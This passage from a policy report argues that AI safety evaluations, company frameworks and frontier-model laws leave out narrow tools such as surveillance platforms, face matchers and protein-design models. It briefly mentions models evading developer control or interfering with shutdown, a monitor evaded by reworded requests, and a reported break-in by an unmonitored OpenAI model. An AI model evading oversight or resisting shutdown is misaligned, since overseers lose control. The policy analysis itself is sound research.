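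Small models can also be general-purpose. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, can translate, summarise and write code. Without a general-purpose model, a campaign could still have a person write a short message and use ranking software to deliver it. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word text, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive, so the text alone had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

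A campaign could also hire people to hold the conversations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether models or humans persuade better overall. Newer experiments favour the models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems beat professional canvassers and champion debaters across 18,978 conversations. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and length, so the AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster.

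Nine-minute conversations with ten million voters would take 1.5 million hours, or about 750 people working full time for a year. A government or a rich party could afford to hire them, though slower typing would raise the number of people needed.

It is uncertain how much harm this could do. Only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people outside a paid study would sit through long political arguments with a machine. Knowing more about the person added less than one point, which counts against fears of personalised propaganda, but the experiments didn't test the years-long relationships with an AI that Amodei's essay describes. A general-purpose model makes persuasion cheaper and somewhat stronger. Persuasion doesn't need general agency as long as people choose the message and the audience, and nobody has yet shown that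 the resulting harm would be severe.

### Could narrow AI threaten humanity's survival?

Someone might accept that narrow tools can kill thousands or strip millions of their rights, and still hold that only general AI could end humanity. The debate is usually about existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

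In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo looked for risks that don't depend on AI systems being autonomous agents with general abilities. He set several aside, including AI-driven addiction, which he thought would be a public health problem rather than a catastrophe, and the failure of an AI system running a power grid, which he thought ordinary precautions would deal with. His four remaining questions were what makes global totalitarianism, war between great powers, and the misuse of AI more likely, and whether AI systems that could suffer might be treated badly. The kinds of misuse he considered included manipulation, from mass propaganda to software that persuades a particular politician. He called the exercise very speculative.

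The totalitarian part of his account is a weak example of severe harm from narrow AI. It assumes technology advanced enough to give a small group a decisive advantage over everyone else, and AI that handles most of the tasks needed to keep that group in power, which requires general agency. Great-power war is a better example, because narrow tools that track missile launchers could make nuclear war more likely.

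One reader replied that Ngo underestimated the risk to essential services, because someone might use narrow AI to manipulate stock markets. The reader cited the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. New rules followed, but some prices became erratic again in August 2015. Both episodes show that automated markets are fragile, though the quick recoveries fit Ngo's view at least as well as the reader's.

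Ngo's original list also included a scenario from Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. In it, AI gets better at achieving what is easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, while people gradually lose influence over what is hard to measure, such as whether anyone is safe. Ngo objected that powerful narrow tools would also help people steer society. Christiano answered that he meant systems that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach goals, not narrow tools. He did not think Facebook's feed steered the future in any meaningful sense, because it doesn't choose posts for their long-term consequences. This prominent candidate for a catastrophe from narrow AI was therefore about general agents, and Ngo removed it from his list, though he and Christiano still disagreed about how such systems would behave over long periods.

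Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue more modestly that AI already acts as a risk factor by changing the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and by damaging the information that societies rely on. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond, though it might not destroy humanity itself. War between great powers is the standard example, since it could lead countries to use or develop weapons of mass destruction. A race for better AI could also raise the risk by discouraging cooperation and safety precautions, even if the AI itself never did anything catastrophic.

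This is plausible, but many things are risk factors, including recessions and bad elections, so the size of the effect matters. If the chance of nuclear war in a decade were 2% and AI-driven rivalry raised it by a tenth, the increase would be 0.2 percentage points. That would be well worth preventing, but it is a different kind of risk from a technology that could kill everyone directly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say they don't estimate the net effect, which would have to include AI's benefits. They also define "near-term AI" as AI that exists or is clearly on the way. In 2022 that was mostly software much weaker than Astra, but the definition now includes Astra, so it doesn't separate narrow tools from general ones.

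Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the assumption that an existential catastrophe has to be a single event. She calls Ord's definition, one decisive moment at which humanity fails, the decisive type, which is usually caused by a superintelligent system. In her accumulative type, smaller harms such as disinformation and surveillance build up until they pass a critical threshold. If she is right, harms that people usually classify as ethical or social problems could be part of an existential risk, and some of those harms need only narrow tools.

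But societies also repair damage. Suppose AI does 5 units of damage to a country's institutions each year, and the country would collapse at 40 units. If the country repairs a fifth of the accumulated damage each year, the total levels off at 25 and the country doesn't collapse. If it repairs only a tenth, the total heads for 50 and passes 40 in the sixteenth year. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore needs evidence that harms outpace repair, and nobody knows where the threshold for collapse is. The most worrying harms would be those that weaken courts, newspapers and elections, because these institutions repair the damage. Australia's courts and its royal commission helped to end and expose Robodebt, but Xinjiang has no equivalent institutions.

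Bales adds that harms can make one another worse. For example, disinformation could make it harder for a country to respond to a cyberattack. He aims only to show that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits. He assumes that AI will soon equal or exceed people at many more tasks, though without insatiable agents that try to take over the world. His argument is therefore about systems much more general than a face matcher.

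The objection is mostly right about what could directly end humanity. None of these arguments includes an example of a narrow tool in use today that could do it. A better biological design tool might one day help experts make a pandemic virus worse than any in nature, and tools for finding missiles could help start a nuclear war, but it is far from certain that either would kill everyone. The objection is not a reason to ignore severe harms that don't threaten human survival, such as the detention of a million people in Xinjiang.

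## Why do capability evaluations pass over narrow tools?

None of OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities would have flagged the police platform in Xinjiang, because it couldn't write malicious code, explain laboratory work or improve an AI model. Developers of frontier models design these tests, known as capability evaluations, to find out whether a new model could cause or enable a severe harm. They decide beforehand which harms to look for, and they usually leave out mass surveillance.

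### From threat model to safeguard

OpenAI's procedure for biological weapons shows how an evaluation works:

1. Staff write a threat model. In one, a person with basic technical training uses a language model to make a known biological weapon.
2. They set a capability threshold. The "High" threshold is meaningful help to such a person, compared with what the tools of 2021 could provide.
3. They test the model with automated questions about five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have reached the threshold.
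4. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study.
5. If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before release. It can train the model to refuse, watch for misuse or restrict access to trusted customers. A model at the higher "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development as well.

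The testers try to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model. They use a version that hardly ever refuses, give it the best supporting software available, and treat the result as a minimum, because users may later find better methods.

OpenAI notes in its Frontier Governance Framework that a low score on some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has it. Language models answer biology questions well, for example, but in a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners with language models did no better at the main set of tasks than beginners with only the internet.

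The procedure applies to frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, to AI agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones, and to certain updates. A face-matching tool is none of these, so the procedure would not apply to it.

### Which dangers do developers look for?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twenty companies had promised to publish such a policy, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of the twelve published policies set capability thresholds. The table, based on METR's list of threat models, shows how many cover each danger.

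| Danger | Policies that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 10, or 11 with Cohere's entry on malware |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomous action | 5 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 |
| Illegal discrimination | 2 |
| Mass surveillance | 0 |

Only Cohere and NVIDIA list discrimination, the danger closest to the Dutch benefits scandal. NVIDIA also considers a model's intended use when it assigns a risk category. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, mentions one kind of narrow tool, biological design tools. It wants to develop measures for them over time, though it says there has been less research on how to evaluate them.

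In the version METR compared, Anthropic's policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated AI research, and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's covered these dangers plus manipulation and misalignment. Google DeepMind (2025) had just extended the misalignment part to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down.

The companies also define their thresholds in ways that leave narrow tools out. Google DeepMind looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause a severe harm, which is close to the second step of the test used here. For weapons, however, it counts only the harm a model adds to a baseline without generative AI. Face matchers and number-plate readers don't generate content, so a similar threshold for surveillance would put even new ones in the baseline. METR quotes a comparable rule from Meta, whose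 thresholds depend on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets all of five criteria. Mass surveillance meets some of them more clearly than others, and how well it meets them also depends on the tools used. A government can use narrow tools to log faces, number plates and telephone calls and search the records, or it can use a general tool, such as a language model, to read everything and judge who is disloyal.

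| Criterion | What it requires | Narrow version | General version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A path to severe harm that frontier AI enables | Fails, as it uses no frontier AI | Passes if the harm counts as severe |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Mostly fails | Partly passes |
| Severe | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Passes only if people use it to kill or injure | The same |
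| Net new | Impossible at that scale, for that actor or at that cost without frontier AI | Fails | Passes for some governments |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible remedy | Depends on the country | Depends on the country |

The accuracy of a face matcher is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the tool will do. The Xinjiang platform could flag people with fixed rules, which takes almost no ability, while London's police do far less harm with a very accurate matcher. A biology test doesn't show whether anyone will attempt an attack either, but it does measure an ability that most people who might want to make a virus lack. A government that wants to watch its citizens can easily buy the software, and is more likely to be short of cameras, legal access to records, or officers to act on the results.

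Surveillance could meet the severity criterion more easily than it first appears. OpenAI's definition of severe harm leaves out the loss of rights, but the company needs only one plausible threat model that ends in severe harm. The reports about Lavender suggest one, in which an army uses data about a whole population to list people and then kills thousands of them. The deaths would count as the severe harm in that case, rather than the surveillance itself.

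The "net new" criterion most clearly excludes narrow tools. An outcome qualifies only if existing tools could not produce it on the same scale, for the same actor or at the same cost. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of existing tools, and Xinjiang's police were already using their platform by early 2018.

The general version does better because it mentions actors and costs. By the earlier estimate, hiring guards to watch every camera in the United States would cost $800 billion a year, while using a general-purpose model would cost about $30 billion. A government that could afford only the model would gain a level of surveillance it could not have had before.

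Whether a harm meets the last criterion depends on a country's institutions. Surveillance usually does its damage gradually, so it rarely counts as instantaneous. Robodebt's victims eventually got their money back through the courts, so that harm was at least partly remediable. Beraja and colleagues found that face recognition made protests less likely in China, so surveillance can weaken one of the means people have of ending it. A state's suppression of all opposition fits OpenAI's description of a harm without a feasible remedy fairly well.

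If OpenAI added the loss of rights to its definition of severe harm, the general version might qualify, but the narrow version still wouldn't because it doesn't need frontier AI.

### What counts as a new risk?

The requirement that a risk be "net new" is a strict form of the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Suppose each new model makes a harmful task 10% easier than the one before. If a developer compared each model only with its predecessor, no single release would look alarming, but after ten releases the task would be about 2.6 times as easy. A fixed baseline such as 2021 avoids this problem, but an ability people had by then never counts as new, even if its use spreads to a hundred more countries.

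Marginal risk also depends on who has the model. Suppose a large police state can already keep detailed files on one million people, and a new model lets it add 100,000. A new junta can keep only 10,000 files without the model, but one million with it. The model adds nearly ten times as much surveillance under the junta, although the police state still watches more people. A company that tests only the model gets the same score in both cases.

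OpenAI may also relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, because OpenAI's safeguards then prevent less harm. It must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

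These conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and they seem reasonable for a dangerous ability that only a few companies have. But hundreds of suppliers could offer face matching, so by the same reasoning, one company's safeguards would prevent almost no harm.

### Dangers outside the main list

OpenAI also has a second list, "Research Categories", for abilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and it studies these further. The list includes long-range autonomy and nuclear weapons, even though OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Government surveillance is similarly hard to study, so secrecy alone would not be a good reason to leave it off. But OpenAI's definition of severe harm applies to this list too.

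OpenAI removed persuasion, a political danger, from its main list in April 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria. The company said that many of the problems needed solutions at a "systemic or societal level". It now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

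In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the policy applies only to specific dangers that OpenAI can name and measure. His objection most obviously concerns dangers that nobody has thought of yet, but mass surveillance also falls outside the policy, even though people have studied it for decades.

### Did the rewrite of 2026 change this?

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and models were now approaching or reaching its highest thresholds. OpenAI's statement described changes to monitoring, alignment and security but did not mention the five criteria or the definition of severe harm.

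Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible for the break-in because it had underestimated what the model could do. Developers decide how much protection a model needs partly by estimating its abilities, so an estimate that is too low can leave even a danger they track without safeguards.

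In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* announced work on another framework, this one for safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, about whether the risk of an activity is acceptable. OpenAI wants something like a safety case before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This framework, too, is mainly about what models might do during training.

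By mid-November the rewrite had made OpenAI more careful about the dangers it already tracked, but there was no sign of a wider list. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new Preparedness Framework from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assessed the company's newest models in the same three categories as before: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In its launch post, quoted in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model it had released that reached High for self-improvement.

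### Where the gap comes from

Capability evaluations pass over narrow tools partly because the abilities are already common. A threshold is useful when some models are below it and others may soon cross it. Face matching is good enough to unlock a phone, and speech recognition is good enough to search calls, so a test for either would give much the same result for every serious product. Developers would learn little from it, and they could not take back the copies people already have.

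The harm also depends on who uses the tool and for what. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this argument about AI in general in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. In one of their examples, phishing, a model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from password theft, because the dangerous part is the link or attachment that the user adds. They concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in email filters.

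Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is very strong for surveillance, because nobody could tell from a face matcher's code whether its watchlist will contain violent offenders or trade unionists. The argument is weaker where the ability is rare. When OpenAI found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in well-protected software, it learned something important about the danger before knowing who the users would be. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to concentrate on early warning of what attackers will be able to do, which gives tests a smaller but still useful role.

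Many narrow tools also come from companies that have no such policy. METR's twelve companies don't include Palantir, Corsight or any of the Ukrainian firms that make drone guidance modules, and none of the twelve is Chinese. A company that develops only face recognition would have little reason to write a policy about biological weapons and runaway AI research, since its product can't contribute to either. Even when a company has a policy, it doesn't necessarily cover the company's narrow products. Amazon sells face recognition software through its cloud service, but its policy sets thresholds for frontier models.

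Narrow tools are tested, but usually for how well they work rather than for the harm they could do. In NIST's tests of face recognition, for example, accuracy counts as a merit. A high score helps a supplier sell its product, whereas a high score on a test of cyberattack skills can oblige a developer to delay a release. Rewarding accuracy makes sense because a less accurate matcher leads the police to stop more innocent people. But accuracy also helps a government looking for dissidents. The error rate alone doesn't show whether an improvement protects bystanders or helps the police find every person at a protest.

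### The case for leaving it this way

Developers can reasonably reply that capability evaluations exist to catch new dangers. Their specialists are limited in number, and a test is most useful when nobody knows the result. OpenAI describes its Critical biological threshold in terms of millions of deaths. If it also tested for every serious social problem, the staff who now look for signs of a pandemic weapon would have less time for that work.

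Developers can also argue that evaluation before release is the wrong way to address political misuse. OpenAI says this about influence operations, and favours monitoring and similar measures once a model is in use. A single request to summarise a telephone call is almost always innocent. No test before release could reveal that one customer will send a million calls and ask the same question about each.

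This is a good argument for not relying on evaluations alone, but its second half assumes that someone is monitoring how the model is used. A company can monitor a model on its own servers but not an open-weight model on a government's computers, and in classified work it may see only what the customer allows. One of OpenAI's safeguards restricts dangerous abilities to users it trusts. That may keep out criminals, but a security agency could well be among the trusted users, and it might want to read everybody's messages. In such cases, the company has to put any limits on the government's use in the contract.

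Moving a danger from the framework to a usage policy also removes it from the framework's commitments. For tracked dangers, OpenAI has committed to testing before release, publishing information about the results, and withholding a model if the safeguards are insufficient. OpenAI makes none of these commitments for persuasion in its framework. It lists manipulation in its newer framework but calls its approach "exploratory" and has not set risk tiers like those it has for cyberattacks.

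Usage policies can't deal with "the rest" when the company that makes the tool has no such policies. The defence works best for OpenAI's own models and doesn't apply to a camera network that runs entirely on specialised software.

### Could developers test for mass surveillance?

After OpenAI signed its contract with the Pentagon, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak proposed on the blog Windows on Theory that AI companies track and report the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance, as they do for bioweapons and cybersecurity. He wanted them to do the same for important automated decisions about individuals, such as choosing whom to prosecute or giving people a "social credit" score. He called these risks no less catastrophic than bioweapons.

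Barak did not set out a test, but his examples suggest what one might measure.

| What a model might do | What testers could measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Identify anonymous writers | Share named correctly, share named wrongly, cost per person | A database that matches email addresses |
| Judge loyalty from conversations | Agreement with views that volunteers gave in a confidential survey | A keyword search |
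| Find grounds to investigate chosen people | Usable cases per officer per day | Officers with ordinary software |
| Notice a political purpose | How often it refuses or raises the problem when each session contains only one file | Experienced human inspectors |

What a model is compared with matters as much as its score. As in the biology trial, researchers could randomly assign people to two teams, one with narrow tools and the other with the same tools plus a general-purpose model. The difference between the teams' results would be the model's marginal contribution. The first team's results would also show how much people can already do with narrow tools, which a test of the model alone can't show.

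A developer could base a threshold on the number of people one officer can watch. If each officer can watch 100 residents, a city of three million needs 30,000 officers, and the government has to worry about whether they will all obey. If a model lets each officer watch 10,000, the city needs only 300. The threshold could fall somewhere between 100 and 10,000 residents per officer, at the point where a ruler could staff the whole operation with loyal followers. Choosing the exact number would require judgment, as does deciding what counts as "meaningful" help to a novice in the biology threshold.

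Safeguards might be easier to build against surveillance than against weapons. Barak points out that imperfect protection can still prevent something that is "mass" by nature. A monitor with only a 1% chance of catching each forbidden request would almost certainly miss a single question about a virus. If someone made 1,000 requests to identify dissidents, the chance that it missed them all would be about one in 23,000 if the misses were independent. They might not be, because a user who found a wording the monitor didn't recognise could use it every time. Someone would also need the authority to cut off the customer after an alert.

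Parts of such a test already exist. Lermen and colleagues, whom Barak cites, have studied how well language models can identify anonymous people from their writing. Barak wrote that researchers still had to build the evaluations, and said he was confident they could do it but less confident that they had enough time. Mass surveillance was not among the threat models in METR's December 2025 comparison or the tracked categories in OpenAI's November 2026 system card.

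The proposal has some weaknesses. Fraud investigators and journalists also need to identify people, so a high score would not show that a model was dangerous in the way that a high score for making nerve agents would. A repressive government could even use published scores to choose which model to buy. Barak recognises that companies could not report everything about classified work, and asks them to disclose at least their process. Outsiders could then check that a company had a procedure, but not whether it had worked.

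His comparison with bioweapons is also a judgment about values as much as about risk. A pandemic could kill millions of people within a year or two, while surveillance might take away the freedom of many more for decades, and there is no common unit for deciding which is worse. But a developer can decide that surveillance is worth testing for without considering the two harms equal.

The test would be most useful for work that governments once needed many people to do, such as reading conversations and preparing cases. It would be less useful for the cameras, face matchers and databases that supply the material. A company that ran the test could refuse to let its model judge people's loyalty, but the police could still use another supplier's software to record who attended a meeting.

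## Why do laws on frontier models leave narrow tools out?

Companies' safety policies are voluntary, but developers of the most capable models now also have legal duties in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. These laws cover models based on how much computation went into training them and how many kinds of task they can do. Nearly all narrow tools are too small to be covered, and the few large ones are excluded because they do too few kinds of task.

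### How much computation is a lot?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that computers perform while training a model. For most language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes a prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works backwards to correct the error.

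One small language model in the guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data, so its training took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP (6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 130 times as much. Developers of models above that threshold must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP.

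Narrow tools usually take much less computation to train. Whisper, the speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, has 1.55 billion parameters in its largest version and was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. It divides each second of sound into 50 steps, so three passes through the audio make about 370 billion steps, and the formula gives roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For an object detector, one can count the operations per picture instead. YOLOX-X, a free detector from the Chinese face recognition company Megvii, uses about 280 billion operations to process a picture and about three times as many to train on one. Megvii trained it on 118,000 pictures, using each 300 times, which comes to about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

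Both estimates are rough, but they could be wrong by a factor of ten without bringing either tool near the legal thresholds.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold of 10²⁵ is higher by | Does it generate human language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX-X, object detector | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 330,000 times | No |
| Whisper, speech recogniser | 3 × 10²¹ | 3,000 times | Yes, but only transcripts and translations |
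| ESM3, free version | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 1,500 times | No |
| The Commission's small language model | 7.5 × 10²² | 130 times | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the small model in the persuasion experiments | 7 × 10²³ | 14 times | Yes |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 9 times | No |

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming a low rental price for chips. At that price, the final training run of the object detector would cost about $20. Developing it cost much more, because people had to design the software and label the pictures.

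### Why a giant transcriber is still not "general-purpose"

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that is hard to check, the European Commission's guidelines add a simpler indication: a model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or pictures or video from a written description. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

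A model can pass this test and still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech. It produces text and used ten times the required compute, but it doesn't qualify if it can only transcribe. Neither does a model that only turns text into speech, like the tool used in the cloned-voice frauds. Even if a company trained a transcriber with 10²⁶ FLOP and sold it to a security service that listens to a whole country, the rules on systemic risk would not apply.

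The draft guidelines set the first threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission's small language model would have been above that threshold but is just below the final one. Raising the threshold affected small language models but not face matchers, which don't generate language at any size.

### The protein model that falls outside

ESM3, a protein-design model, is the best test of these rules because it is a narrow tool that might contribute to a danger they were written to address. The AI Act's explanatory text mentions biological weapons as a systemic risk. It also suggests that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters.

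The guidelines, however, suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. It generates amino acid sequences and cannot hold a conversation. The guidelines also list models of "physical systems" as an example of models outside the rules, and Qureshi and colleagues think this example closely matches ESM3. A model that is not general-purpose cannot be classed as a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

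The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below 10²⁵ FLOP, and an annex to the AI Act lists the criteria. One is the type of input and output, with biological sequences as an example. But a model that handles only biological sequences will normally have been excluded already.

Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, proposed two ways for the Commission to close the gap without new legislation. It could declare that protein sequences are a language, since the guidelines don't require a human language. Or it could use the guidelines' exception for models that fail the simple test but are still unusually general, and accept generality within biology. The first seems strained, since a string of amino acids can't give a beginner advice. The second is more natural, because ESM3 can predict a protein's shape, suggest its function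 and design a new one, though a court might doubt that these tasks are different enough to be a "wide range".

Qureshi and colleagues prefer that the Commission both designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose. That would solve the problem most directly but take years. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, didn't make this change. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the systemic-risk category still covers only general-purpose models.

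Sources also disagree about which version of ESM3 took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ for the smallest version, which anyone can download. But by their own figures it has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, which implies only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens). Hopkins gives roughly 10²⁴ for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, and that fits the formula much better.

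President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Training the largest version of ESM3 took about ten times the biological threshold. Training the free version took about a fifteenth of it, unless the developers repeated the data many times. So the order would have covered the version available only through the company's service, which has safety filters, and missed the one that users can run on their own computers.

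### Which harms the laws count

A model that passes both filters is subject to rules about particular dangers, but these would not cover most narrow-tool harms either. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to meet their duties, lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is broader and covers fundamental rights and "society as a whole". Developers who follow the code must therefore also look for other risks, but only those from their own general-purpose models.

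Besides its thresholds for deaths and damage, California's definition of catastrophic risk has a condition about what the frontier model does. The model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
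- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition. Its first item describes a system whose broad knowledge makes up for what an attacker lacks, and its second and third describe a system that acts by itself. Under this report's test, these are close to the harms that need more than narrow tools.

NotPetya did far more damage than the financial threshold requires, but its makers used no frontier model, so an identical attack today would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law. The police platform in Xinjiang would meet none of the law's criteria. The clause about human oversight also excludes some harms done with the most capable models. If officials used a frontier model to compile a list of dissidents and then arrested them, people would be directing the operation throughout, so the arrests would not count either, even if dozens of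 prisoners died.

### What Congress and the companies propose

Federal proposals would make American rules stricter but not much broader. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish safety reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, lists much the same autonomous crimes as California's law. Like that law, the bill also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A lawful bombing campaign that the military planned with a frontier model would therefore not count as a catastrophic risk, however many people it killed.

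Anthropic published its own proposal in June. Quartz (2026) reported that it would apply to models above 10²⁵ FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research. The four dangers it lists are biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. Under the proposal, the government could block or delay the release of a model that posed one of these dangers.

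Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlining legislation that would put outside evaluators inside the leading companies, let the government block risky training, and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would seriously constrain a company like his own but would not affect a supplier of number-plate readers.

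The US government was already intervening without a new law, but these interventions were also directed at frontier models. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of such models on criteria it had not specified.

These laws and bills impose similar duties partly because legislators have borrowed from one another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found four measures that recur in American and foreign rules, including a written safety framework, publication of that framework and an assessment of the model's risks.

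### What the Bletchley Declaration said

Governments once included some narrow tools when they described frontier AI. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration at the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England. They described the "frontier" of AI as highly capable general-purpose models, together with "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm".

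The declaration included narrow tools only if their capabilities matched or exceeded those of the most advanced models of the day. A leading protein-design model might meet that description, but a number-plate reader would not, although it can do a great deal of harm if misused. The declaration also created no legal duties, so it did not have to specify exactly which tools it covered.

Six months after the Bletchley summit, companies promised safety policies at the Seoul summit. Their definition of frontier AI closely followed the Bletchley wording for general-purpose models but left out the phrase about narrow AI. Biden's order, signed two days before the Bletchley summit began, came closest to a working rule for dangerous narrow models. Its biological threshold lasted less than 15 months, and none of the laws described here has replaced it.

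Lawmakers may have left narrow tools out because companies need to know whether a law applies to them. A declaration can mention "relevant" narrow AI, but in a law, "narrow AI that could cause harm" might include anything from a protein model to a spam filter. Training compute is a fairly clear test, and the companies that use the most are few and well known.

### Would a lower threshold help?

Lowering the thresholds would not by itself bring most narrow tools under these laws. A face matcher, for example, would still fail the test of generality. Legislators would have to remove that test as well, and then choose a new threshold.

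To cover the object detector in the table, these laws would need a threshold of about 10¹⁹ FLOP, one-millionth of the EU's. A single Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, can perform that many operations in about nine hours at its full theoretical speed. The laws would then also apply to weather models, chess programs, photo-sharpening software, and many student projects.

Suppose 100,000 models were above the new threshold and 100 of them could contribute to severe harm. Spending one day on each model would keep about 450 officials busy for a year, and 99.9% of that time would go to harmless models. The officials would probably learn little about the other 100, because a detector that finds people in pictures works the same way in a rescue drone as in an armed one.

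The law would still miss the smallest tools. The smallest version of the same detector, which can run on a cheap chip, performs about a billion operations per picture. Training it for the same number of passes would take roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, a hundredth of the new threshold. Fixed rules, like those in Robodebt and MiDAS, need no training, so no compute threshold above zero could include them.

A lower compute threshold for a single field might work better, as the 2023 order attempted for biology, but Heim and Koessler are unsure that it would. Specialised biological tools generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a large number of laboratories could cross a threshold low enough to cover them. The abilities of these tools also depend more on data quality than those of general-purpose models do, and researchers know less about how they grow with compute.

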